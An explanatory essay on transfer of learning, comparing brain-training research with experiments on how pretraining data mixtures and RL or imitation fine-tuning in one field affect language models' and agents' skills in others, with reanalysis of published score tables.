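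If schooling had raised general ability, people with more schooling should have done better on every test, especially those most closely tied to the general factor. The researchers compared this explanation with one in which schooling improved particular skills directly, and with a mixture of the two. The model with only direct effects fitted the data best. It linked schooling to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to recalling stories, but not to the other three, which tested holding digits, letters or positions in mind.

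This doesn't settle the dispute, because all three versions fitted the data well and the researchers had only one childhood test to compare with ten later ones. Schooling could also have raised general ability in youth, with the effect fading over the next 50 years. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) gives reasons to expect some broader effect, since school makes heavy demands on memory and reasoning while children are still developing. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't decide the question either, because most of the studies they analyzed reported separate tests rather than a general factor.

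### Why skills go together

In the Scottish results, the correlations between the ten tests ranged from 0.16 to 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists find positive correlations like these in almost any varied set of mental tests. Yet when people practise one skill, their other skills rarely improve much.

The two findings are compatible, because skills can be correlated without affecting one another. Suppose a person's vocabulary score is the sum of general ability and a knack for words, and their puzzle score is the sum of the same general ability and a knack for puzzles. If all three vary equally and independently between people, general ability accounts for half the variation in each score, and the correlation between the scores is 0.5. If a vocabulary course then adds 10 points to everyone's knack for words, their vocabulary scores rise by 10, their puzzle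 scores don't change, and the correlation is still 0.5.

Sala and Gobet found that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on mental tests than people who don't play. They think this is because more able people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Expert players also rely on knowing tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which is no use outside chess.

A correlation between skills is therefore not evidence for or against transfer. In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that a general factor could arise without any single underlying ability, if improving one skill during childhood helps improve others. A few weeks of training later in life might not reveal this process.

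### From people to machines

People in these experiments already have general ability before they start practising. Faloon, for example, used what he knew about running to work out his own method of turning digits into running times. The experiments test whether practice can add to an ability like that, not how a person or a machine could acquire it. They give some reason to think that the 10,000-hour student in Sutskever's story would get little use from the extra practice outside competitions, but they don't show what the same practice would do to a language model.

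People also don't usually forget how to cook while learning chess, whereas training a model on one task can change the weights it uses for others. Gobet and Sala could reasonably assume that brain training does no harm, and so treat an average effect of zero as a sign that it has no effect on anyone. That assumption would be unsafe for a model, because an average of zero might result from large gains on some tasks and equally large losses on others.

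The theory of shared elements may well apply to models, but people can't easily tell which tasks share elements inside a network. A legal contract and a computer program look very different, yet both depend on definitions, conditions and exceptions. A model might use some of the same weights for each, so transfer between such tasks could be nearer than it looks to people.

A model might improve after training on algebra simply because it has had more practice at following instructions or laying out its answers, so studies of models need an active comparison group too. Researchers can give an identical copy of the model the same amount of training on something else, which psychologists can't do with a student.

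## Next-word prediction: how a narrow training goal produces broad skill

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word, a task engineers used for decades only in small jobs. Speech-recognition software can't always distinguish "recognise speech" from "wreck a nice beach" by sound alone. From the 1970s, researchers at IBM gave their software statistics on which words tend to follow which, so that it could choose the likelier sentence. Phones later used similar statistics to suggest the next word of a text message.

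Those programs were clearly narrow. Today's language models start with the same task, yet they can translate, calculate and write software. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, gives a mundane reason for using this task. Training a large network takes trillions of examples with known answers, and ordinary text supplies them because each word is the correct prediction from the words before it.

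### What a rare skill is worth

Predicting the word after "the capital of France is" requires knowing some geography, and predicting the number after "47 + 38 =" requires arithmetic. A model makes smaller errors when it learns any regularity in the text, so training can reward a skill that nobody set out to teach.

How much training rewards a skill depends on how often the skill matters. Developers measure a model's error, or loss, from the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss for that word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all words.

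Suppose that one word in a million is the answer to a sum, and that learning to add raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9. This lowers the loss on each of those words by 4.5 nats, but lowers the average loss over all words by only 0.0000045 nats. Learning a grammar rule that affects one word in a hundred, and raises the right word's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers the average loss by about 0.0018 nats, or about 400 times as much.

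Rare skills may come late because training mostly moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, so a model is likely to learn grammar first. Learning arithmetic reduces the loss only slightly, but that reduction matters more once the model has learned the common patterns. A larger model also has more room for rare skills, and a larger collection of text has more examples of them.

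The calculation shows that a perfect predictor would need arithmetic, but training might not produce it, because a model can also reduce its loss by memorising answers. A model could memorise all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. But there are 8.1 billion sums of two five-digit numbers, so to do well on those it has to learn something like carrying.

*Process vs. Product* questions whether text can teach a model long procedures, because people usually publish a finished product, such as a working program, without the debugging or other work behind it. GPT-4, for example, got 3523 × 5573 wrong in all ten attempts. The post also points out that training gives every word equal weight, so a model gets much more practice at matching tone and word choice than at reasoning.

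Models seem to learn more from text that shows the work. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced part of a model's mathematical text with passages that set out explicit steps, without changing the total amount of mathematics. The model's maths scores rose by an average of 17.56%, although they fell slightly on easy word problems. The chosen passages were about five times as long as ordinary ones, so the steps may not account for the whole gain.

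### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, OpenAI tested what a model could learn to do from next-word prediction alone. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues suspected that existing systems were narrow because developers trained them on one task at a time. The two most ambitious attempts to train a system on many tasks had used 10 and 17. Radford and colleagues thought a general system might need hundreds or thousands, each with its own hand-made data.

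Web pages, however, contain examples of people doing many of these tasks. On one page in OpenAI's training data, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and that it's better in French: "parfum". To predict "parfum", a model needs to know some French. A model that predicted all the text perfectly would also predict the answers in it, and so would perform every task the text demonstrates.

OpenAI trained four models on text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights. The researchers then gave GPT-2 tasks without further training. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", to the end of the article.

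The results were mostly poor, and Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance "far from use-able". It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, more than five times as many as the smallest model, but systems designed for the task answered 30% to 50%. Its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. They got clearly worse without the prompt "TL;DR:", so GPT-2 had learned to associate the phrase with summarizing.

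Translation was the most informative test. OpenAI had tried to remove every non-English page from GPT-2's training data, which left only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used. On a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French and 11.5 when translating into English. The best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5 into English. GPT-2 was trained on the same small amount of French in both cases, so its higher score into English probably reflects how much English it had learned, which looks like a weak form of transfer.

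GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights and much the same training method. Given a few examples in its prompt, it got two-digit additions right almost every time and three-digit additions about 80% of the time, but fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit sums right, so arithmetic did come late. The drop in accuracy with longer numbers suggests that GPT-3 had learned only part of the procedure. OpenAI found fewer than 1% of the three-digit test sums in the training text, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers.

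The best models in 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems and can work on software for hours. But developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining, let models write out their reasoning, and give them tools such as calculators. The abilities of current models are therefore weak evidence of what next-word prediction can do by itself. Smaller experiments, in which researchers control everything the model reads, provide stronger evidence.

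### Adding computer code

Researchers test what one kind of text contributes by training the same model several times from scratch and changing only the text. They have done this most often with computer code. Many developers believe that code improves reasoning in general, and Meta raised the share of code in its training text from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million weights, each on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%. Compared with the model trained on no code, the one trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on tests of reasoning in ordinary language (a score of 50 would become 51.7), and the one trained only on code scored 18.3% lower. Scores for factual knowledge fell by 3.4% with 25% code, 31% with 75% and 86% with only code.

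Another model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code first and then 200 billion of mostly ordinary text. Its reasoning scores were 8.8% higher than those of a model trained on 400 billion tokens of ordinary text, but its knowledge scores were about 14% lower. Code therefore seems to improve reasoning but weaken factual knowledge. The effects on reasoning were similar in models with 2.8 billion weights.

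Zhao and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier researchers counted too much as code, including web-page markup, which is full of ordinary writing. They removed only pure programs from one model's training data, kept pages that mix code with explanation, and replaced the programs with more of the other data. The model trained on the programs scored 14.38% lower on mathematics than the one trained without them. It scored 23% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47% lower on the harder OlympiadBench.

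The second of these figures doesn't hold up in the four smaller models that Zhao and colleagues trained as a check. Two were ordinary networks, and the other two contained 16 or 32 sub-networks and used only some of them for each word.

| Model | MATH score with programs | MATH score without | OlympiadBench score with programs | OlympiadBench score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
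| 5 billion weights | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| 16 sub-networks | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| 32 sub-networks | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |

After training on programs, all four models scored lower on MATH but higher on OlympiadBench. Each model's average score across all its listed maths tests fell by only about one or two points.

Even this loss may not mean that programs interfere with mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues removed the programs, mathematical text filled part of the space, so the model without programs also trained on more maths. The experiment shows that programs are less efficient for learning maths than the text that replaced them, but it can't show whether they do any harm beyond taking up that space. Studies of brain training have the same problem with their comparison groups.

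Code may also affect different kinds of reasoning differently. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine text mixtures that were 25% to 45% code. Models with 1 billion weights tended to score lower on two tests about everyday physical events when trained on more code, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. They tended to score higher on three tests of other everyday reasoning, including social situations, but those correlations were only 0.24 to 0.51, which could easily be chance with nine mixtures. Some of the effects also changed direction in models of other sizes.

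The effect of extra material can depend on what else the model reads. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) kept 70% of a small model's training text the same and used the other 30% for realistic programming exercises, artificial puzzles on skills like searching and planning, or a mixture. Each model then had 20 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. It solved 19.5% of them when the other 30% was all exercises, 22.6% when a quarter of that portion was puzzles, and 15.9% when it was all puzzles. A model that read neither exercises nor puzzles solved 16.5%.

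The models solved about five more problems when a few puzzles were added to their training, and just one fewer when they trained only on puzzles, so the exact order is uncertain. It is clearer that they improved at most of the puzzles they practised. As with Thorndike and Woodworth's rectangle-guessers, this improvement was a poor guide to whether the practice helped with anything else.

### Training on patterns without words

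Code contains English words and deals with ordinary subjects such as money and dates, so material with no language in it gives a cleaner test of transfer. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of 144 cells, each in one of ten states. At each step, a rule determined every cell's next state from the cells around it. The model had to predict what came next in a series of grids. Each series followed its own randomly generated rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

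Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary text. The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on up to 98 billion tokens of text. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was about 6% lower than that of a model trained only on the text. Its average loss was therefore about 0.06 nats lower, the same reduction it would get from learning some 14,000 skills as rare as the arithmetic in the earlier example. Starting with ordinary text instead of grids helped less, even with ten times as many tokens.

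The gains in reasoning were less consistent. Given 32 attempts at each school maths problem, a model with 1.6 billion weights that had seen the grids solved 37.9% of them, compared with 36.6% for one that hadn't. On a collection of varied tests, the score after four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. On the main programming test, the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers then reset different parts of the grid-trained network to see which mattered. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which let a model look back at earlier words. Grid training gave these layers many more components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern, a first step towards copying what came after it. Finding earlier patterns is useful for both grids and prose, so it is a shared element of the kind Thorndike and Woodworth had in mind. Keeping some of the other trained weights made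 the model worse at web text, so the same training produced both positive and negative transfer.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) describes similar experiments with formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow exact grammatical rules, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Lee and colleagues found that training on brackets helped less than training on the grids with predicting text, but about as much with programming when the models had many attempts. This may be because programs also have nested structures.

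These results are the clearest signs of far transfer in pretraining, because grids of numbers contain nothing about the subjects of ordinary prose. But the models were small, and the largest current ones are trained on trillions of words. The advantage lasted throughout training on 98 billion tokens, but Lee and colleagues didn't test whether it would last through a hundred times as many.

### More languages, and more robots

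Adding text in other human languages has mixed effects. In 2023, Tyler Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, trained more than 10,000 small models on combinations of over 250 languages. For a language with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to a third more text in the language itself. Languages with similar grammar helped most. Adding other languages consistently made the models worse at languages that already had plenty of text, perhaps because the models, with at most 45 million weights, had too little capacity.

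Robot training data is similarly scarce, since somebody has to record a real machine doing each task. In 2023, Google DeepMind and other laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a dataset covering 527 skills and 22 kinds of robot. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a network trained on the combined data beat the original methods in four of the five settings that had little data of their own. Where data was plentiful, it didn't beat a network trained for the particular robot.

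Google DeepMind reports much the same about its own later system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Data from other robots helped a humanoid, which had little data of its own, more than it helped ALOHA, a two-armed robot with a lot. The humanoid could also perform skills that appeared only in the other robots' data. That goes further than Gato, which needed examples of each task it performed, but the humanoid's skills still came from data on robots doing the same tasks.

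*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) measured how much a robot arm gains from demonstrations by another robot or by people. The researchers recorded 400 demonstrations of clearing a table with one robot arm, about seven and a half hours in total, and used them to train a different arm. The second arm did better than it had without them, but not as well as after training on its own demonstrations. Recordings of people clearing tables had a similar effect, bringing the second arm's score to 25%, compared with 65% from its own demonstrations.

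Data from another robot may be most useful when it shows how the two robots' bodies correspond. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) gave a pretrained network 50 demonstrations by a target robot and varied the other data it received. Varied data was the most helpful for handling new camera angles, but matched recordings of two robots doing the same task in the same scene were more helpful for handling a differently shaped gripper. On real robots, adding matched recordings raised the success rate by an average of 22.5% over a large unmatched collection, although the researchers tested only a few starting positions.

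Pooling data from different robots can also do harm. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) trained one network for many walking robots on recordings that included many poor performances. Several four-legged robots improved substantially, but two humanoids, which had few similar robots in the data, became much worse than when trained alone. Average performance across the robots also fell. With recordings of expert walking, the shared network did as well as the separate ones.

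Most of this is near transfer, between robots doing the same kind of task. Even so, the robots differ from the car in the original argument, whose parking camera gains nothing from a better camera on another model of car. Robots with little data of their own gain the most from other robots' data, just as languages with little data gain the most from other languages. If the same is true of skills in general, training on common tasks would help mainly with rare ones, which are also the hardest to teach directly.

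### Whether the technology was ever narrow

Next-word prediction is an example of a narrow tool becoming general if models became broad by transfer, applying what they learned in one area to others. If they instead became broad by accumulating separate skills, next-word prediction was never narrow in the relevant sense, because its training text covered nearly everything.

Broad training text wasn't enough to produce broad skill without a method that could learn general rules from it. In 2007, Google trained a word predictor on up to two trillion words to improve its translation software, more than six times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. The predictor counted how often each sequence of up to five words occurred. This helped the software choose more natural sentences, but the predictor couldn't translate or calculate by itself, because a table of five-word sequences doesn't contain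 rules such as how to carry digits.

The method also needed broad text. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained a modern network only on code, it learned to program but had almost no factual knowledge and was worse at reasoning in ordinary language. So engineers made the tool general by combining a better learning method with text about almost everything. They didn't do this by adding functions to autocomplete, the route the car argument rules out.

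Researchers could test how much of a model's breadth comes from transfer by removing a subject entirely from its training text, then training it on that subject. If breadth comes only from the range of subjects in the training text, the model should learn the removed subject no better than an untrained network would. GPT-2's French results and the cellular automata experiments are partial versions of this test. Both suggest some transfer, but OpenAI's filter missed 10 megabytes of French, and the automata experiments used only small models.

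A stronger version would vary breadth without changing the amount of text. One model might be trained on a billion words about five subjects and another on a billion words about 500, with chemistry missing from both. Both would then be trained on the same short chemistry course. If the second model learned faster, the variety of subjects must have helped. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) reports a similar result for walking robots, in which adding more types of body broadened ability more than adding more data from the same bodies.

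With text, the hard part is removing the subject, since chemistry, for example, also appears in cookbooks and crime novels. Researchers could avoid this problem by training one model on a wide range of text written before 1930, when there were no electronic computers or programming languages, and a second model on equally old text about only a few subjects. They could then give both models the same textbook on the programming language Python. If the model trained on more subjects learned Python faster, the reason couldn't be that its earlier training text had covered programming.

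## Experiments that train a language model in one field and test it in others

Pretraining text covers so many subjects that researchers can rarely tell which subject improved which ability. Training a model in a single field after pretraining gives a clearer test, because researchers can compare the trained model with the original in fields that the new training didn't cover.

### Learning mathematics by trial and by imitation

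In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. The Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained this 14-billion-weight model but had not yet turned it into an assistant.

The researchers trained one copy of the model with RL, rewarding solutions that ended in the right answer. They trained another copy with supervised fine-tuning to imitate long solutions written by a larger Qwen model, using only those with correct answers.

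| Test | Subject | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
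| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HEAD-QA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false answers | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RL raised all twelve scores. Imitation taught the model nearly as much mathematics but lowered seven scores, including the last four, which depend less on step-by-step reasoning.

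Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had released. The models trained by RL consistently did better outside mathematics than those trained by imitation. The models differed in many other ways, so the experiment with copies of a single model is stronger evidence.

The two methods probably differ because a model in RL practises on its own answers, so the training only makes some of them more likely. Imitation pushes the model towards someone else's wording in every sentence. Huan and colleagues asked both copies to write a resignation email. They counted the words and word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently at that point in the text, and found 14 after RL and 158 after imitation. The 158 included many instances of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which are useful for checking a proof but don't help in writing a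 resignation email.

Some of the losses after imitation may come from the format of the model's answers rather than from lost knowledge. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score far more than the model's 2.3%. The model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise. That is a fault, but it doesn't mean the model had forgotten any facts.

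### An index that depends on one test

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It uses relative gains, so a rise from 40 to 50 counts as 25%.

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) ÷ (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

An index above zero means positive transfer. An index of 100 would mean that other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores.

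For the RL copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. On the other four reasoning tests, they were 35% for GPQA, 37% for LiveCodeBench, 511% for ACPBench and 7% for HEAD-QA, an average of 148%. The index is therefore about 84. Huan and colleagues report 79.6, which doesn't match the scores in their table.

Most of the 84 comes from ACPBench, where the starting score was very low. Without that test, the average relative gain falls to 26% and the index to about 15. Similarly, the index for the four remaining tests is 29, but it would be about 5 without CoQA.

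The low starting score on ACPBench, 10.7%, is also doubtful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and got 54.3%. The model could evidently answer many of the questions, so the difference probably lies in how the two teams asked the questions or read the answers. Much of the apparent gain in planning may have come from the model learning to present its answers properly.

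The index can also mislead when a model learns little mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained another copy to imitate shorter solutions, and it gained only 18% on the mathematics tests. Dividing by this small gain gives an index of 741.5 for the other reasoning tests, although the copy became worse at programming and at healthcare questions.

Plain differences in score are a better guide. RL in mathematics raised scores by 15.1 points in graduate-level science, 10.9 in programming and 2.6 on healthcare exams. Some of these gains may also come from better presentation. But if the training had improved only mathematical ability, the science and programming scores should not have changed.

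### The same mathematics in another model

Cheng and colleagues repeated the RL experiment with almost the same problems. They used Qwen3-14B-Base again and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-weight model from Google. The table shows how many points the scores changed on some of their tests.

| Test | Change in Qwen | Change in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
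| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse (requests to other software) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | −6.7 | −1.0 |

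Cheng and colleagues used 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of them. A few of those changes were too small to mean much. On HEAD-QA, for example, Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5. The differences in planning, tool use and common sense are harder to dismiss.

Cheng and colleagues' scores on the four reasoning tests that Huan and colleagues used for their index give an index of about 20 for Qwen and about −34 for Gemma. The comparison is not exact because one of the mathematics tests is different, but the result for Qwen is still much closer to 15 than to 84.

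The two models also differed in their earlier training. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen came straight from pretraining. Gemma had less to gain from learning how to answer test questions, and it hardly improved at mathematics, the field it was trained in, so there may have been little improvement to transfer to other fields.

Even Qwen's results differed between experiments. Its starting IFEval and HaluEval scores were similar in both, but RL raised them in Huan and colleagues' experiment and lowered each by more than six points in Cheng and colleagues'. On AIME 2024, Qwen reached 55.7% in one experiment and 33.1% in the other. The teams' settings must have mattered, so a change of a few points in a single experiment is weak evidence of transfer in either direction.

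Cheng and colleagues give an example of how mathematics training can spoil an unrelated skill. In one ToolUse question, the model must request five facts about axolotls from another program. The original Qwen wrote the correct request. The trained version wrote the same request but didn't stop there. It made up further exchanges with the program and repeated the request several times, so it failed the question.

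### Choosing among existing strategies

Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Suppose a model tackles problems with algebra 50% of the time, by listing every case 30%, and with a diagram 20%. It then trains on problems that algebra and listing can solve but diagrams can't.

In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, a long enough run of RL removes the diagrams and keeps the other two strategies in their original ratio. Algebra rises to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, and listing to 37.5%. If a task in another field needs algebra, the language model's chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 50% to 62.5%, although it has learned nothing about that field. If a task can be solved only with a diagram, that chance falls from 20% to zero. In practice, training stops earlier, so diagrams would become rare rather than disappear.

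The same training can therefore make one model better and another worse. On a test with two questions that need algebra for every one that needs a diagram, the model above would choose the right method 40% of the time before training and about 42% afterwards. A model that started out using algebra 30% of the time, listing 50% and diagrams 20% would go from about 27% to 25%.

Which strategies carry over to a new field also depends on how closely the model's internal representations of the new tasks resemble those of the training problems. This is another reason two models can carry over different strategies.

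According to this explanation, imitation is riskier because it strengthens only the strategies in the examples. When Gemma imitated solutions from the larger Qwen model, it got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. When Qwen3-14B-Base imitated a related model, it got worse on ten of the tests and better on four.

To look for such changes, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before RL and 16 after, and had another language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, Qwen had to find the two closest values in a list that were at least a certain distance apart. The original Qwen used an efficient search in eight answers, compared every pair in six and tried something else in two. After RL, it used the efficient search in all 16.

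About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that the original model hadn't used on that question. Some of these strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

An experiment with random rewards also provides evidence that RL can bring out existing abilities. In June 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that RL raised the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model by about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by about 21 when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, which again suggests that the starting model matters a lot.

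If RL only reweights strategies, it should make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Cheng and colleagues tested this by allowing 1,024 attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 25.

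On a set of puzzles called BoxNet, however, the share that Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues point out that reweighting could explain this too. A model that uses a good strategy once in 10,000 attempts will usually seem unable to solve the problem. If training makes the strategy 100 times as common, the model will seem to have gained an ability.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because the account can explain gains or losses, and wider or narrower coverage, after the results are known. A much harder test of the theory would be to measure the models' preferences first and use them to predict which test scores would improve, but Cheng and colleagues did not do this.

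Reweighting would be a limited kind of transfer. Practice at algebra could help a model use the physics it already knows, but could not teach it any more physics. The practical benefit might still be large, since a strategy that works once in 1,000 attempts is of little use until training makes it succeed more often.

### Five small worlds

Two studies from June 2025 had already found that transfer was uneven. Chuxuan Hu and colleagues trained models by RL in single fields and also compared published models with the models they were trained from. Performance improved substantially on tasks similar to the training problems, but the gains were inconsistent on other tasks and could disappear in fields that needed a different pattern of reasoning. Another group built Guru, a collection of RL problems in six fields, and found that some fields benefited much more readily than others from training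 in different fields.

Those studies mostly used questions that a model answers in one go. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied AI agents, which are models that work in steps by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. They used five simulated environments:

- WebShop, where the agent finds and buys products on a website
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine
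- TextCraft, where it makes objects by following recipes from the game Minecraft
- ALFWorld, where it does household chores described in text
- BabyAI, where it moves around a grid and handles objects.

Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights in one environment at a time. The table shows how many points the model gained or lost in each environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
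|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the environment where the model trained and 3.4 points in the others, or about a twelfth as much. For a model with 3 billion weights, the gain in the others was about a fifteenth as much. Gains of this size in other tasks would add up to a lot over many tasks, but nobody knows whether they would hold across 1,000 varied ones. All five environments involve reading short descriptions and choosing the next action, so they may have more in common than most tasks do.

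Some of the transfer has a clear cause. Before this training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box and struggled to find the important details in the results. Training in SearchQA taught it to search for the details that mattered and pick out useful information, which also helped it shop.

The worst case of negative transfer also involved WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to rely on this list and so performed poorly in environments without one.

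But the 3-billion-weight model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. So dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation unless only the larger model became dependent. Luck in training could also explain part of the difference.

Xi and colleagues then trained models in one environment after another, which is close to the process in the car argument. They trained the 7-billion-weight model in WebShop and then in TextCraft. It ended up slightly better at TextCraft than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. A model trained in all five environments in turn did about as well as one trained in all five at once, although it lost more of its skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA than in the others.

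A model can therefore learn new skills without losing many of the earlier ones, but losses on untrained tasks could also accumulate. Training in TextCraft raised the WebShop score to 38.3, and further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0.

### Whether pretraining explains the pattern

The researchers who built Guru attributed the unevenness to pretraining. In their experiments, training a model in other fields readily improved its mathematics, programming and science, which they argued it had seen far more of in pretraining. Logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables mostly needed training of their own. Their explanation is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' account, since RL can't strengthen a strategy that pretraining never supplied.

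The later experiments fit this explanation poorly. After RL in mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model gained 11.8 points in planning but only 0.9 on healthcare exams, although there is surely much more text about medicine than about the formal planning problems in ACPBench. Gemma lost points in graduate-level science and hardly changed on LiveCodeBench, though under this explanation it should have improved on both.

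In Xi and colleagues' table, the model improved at BabyAI after training in any of the other environments. Its score on SearchQA, where the questions are about the kind of facts that are common on the web, changed by little more than two points at most unless it trained on SearchQA itself. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills transfer most easily to environments that require little background knowledge, which is almost the opposite of the Guru explanation. They also think that ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to improve at because both give the model little useful feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action.

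The two explanations may apply to different obstacles. Answering a healthcare question often requires a particular fact that practice at algebra or shopping can't supply. A planning problem may only require the model to work through the steps carefully, which practice in other fields could encourage. If so, rich pretraining would be necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

This is still partly guesswork, because outsiders don't know exactly what text Alibaba and Google used. To test it properly, researchers would have to pretrain several models on different amounts of text about one subject and then give them all the same RL in another.

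### From office work to software

Stronger claims of transfer come from studies of larger agents. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, trained an open Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, which involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsers, and typically take 30 to 40 steps.

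The trained model nevertheless improved at software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems in real software projects, its success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests how well a model works with typed commands, it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. The model also improved on three tests of general tool use.

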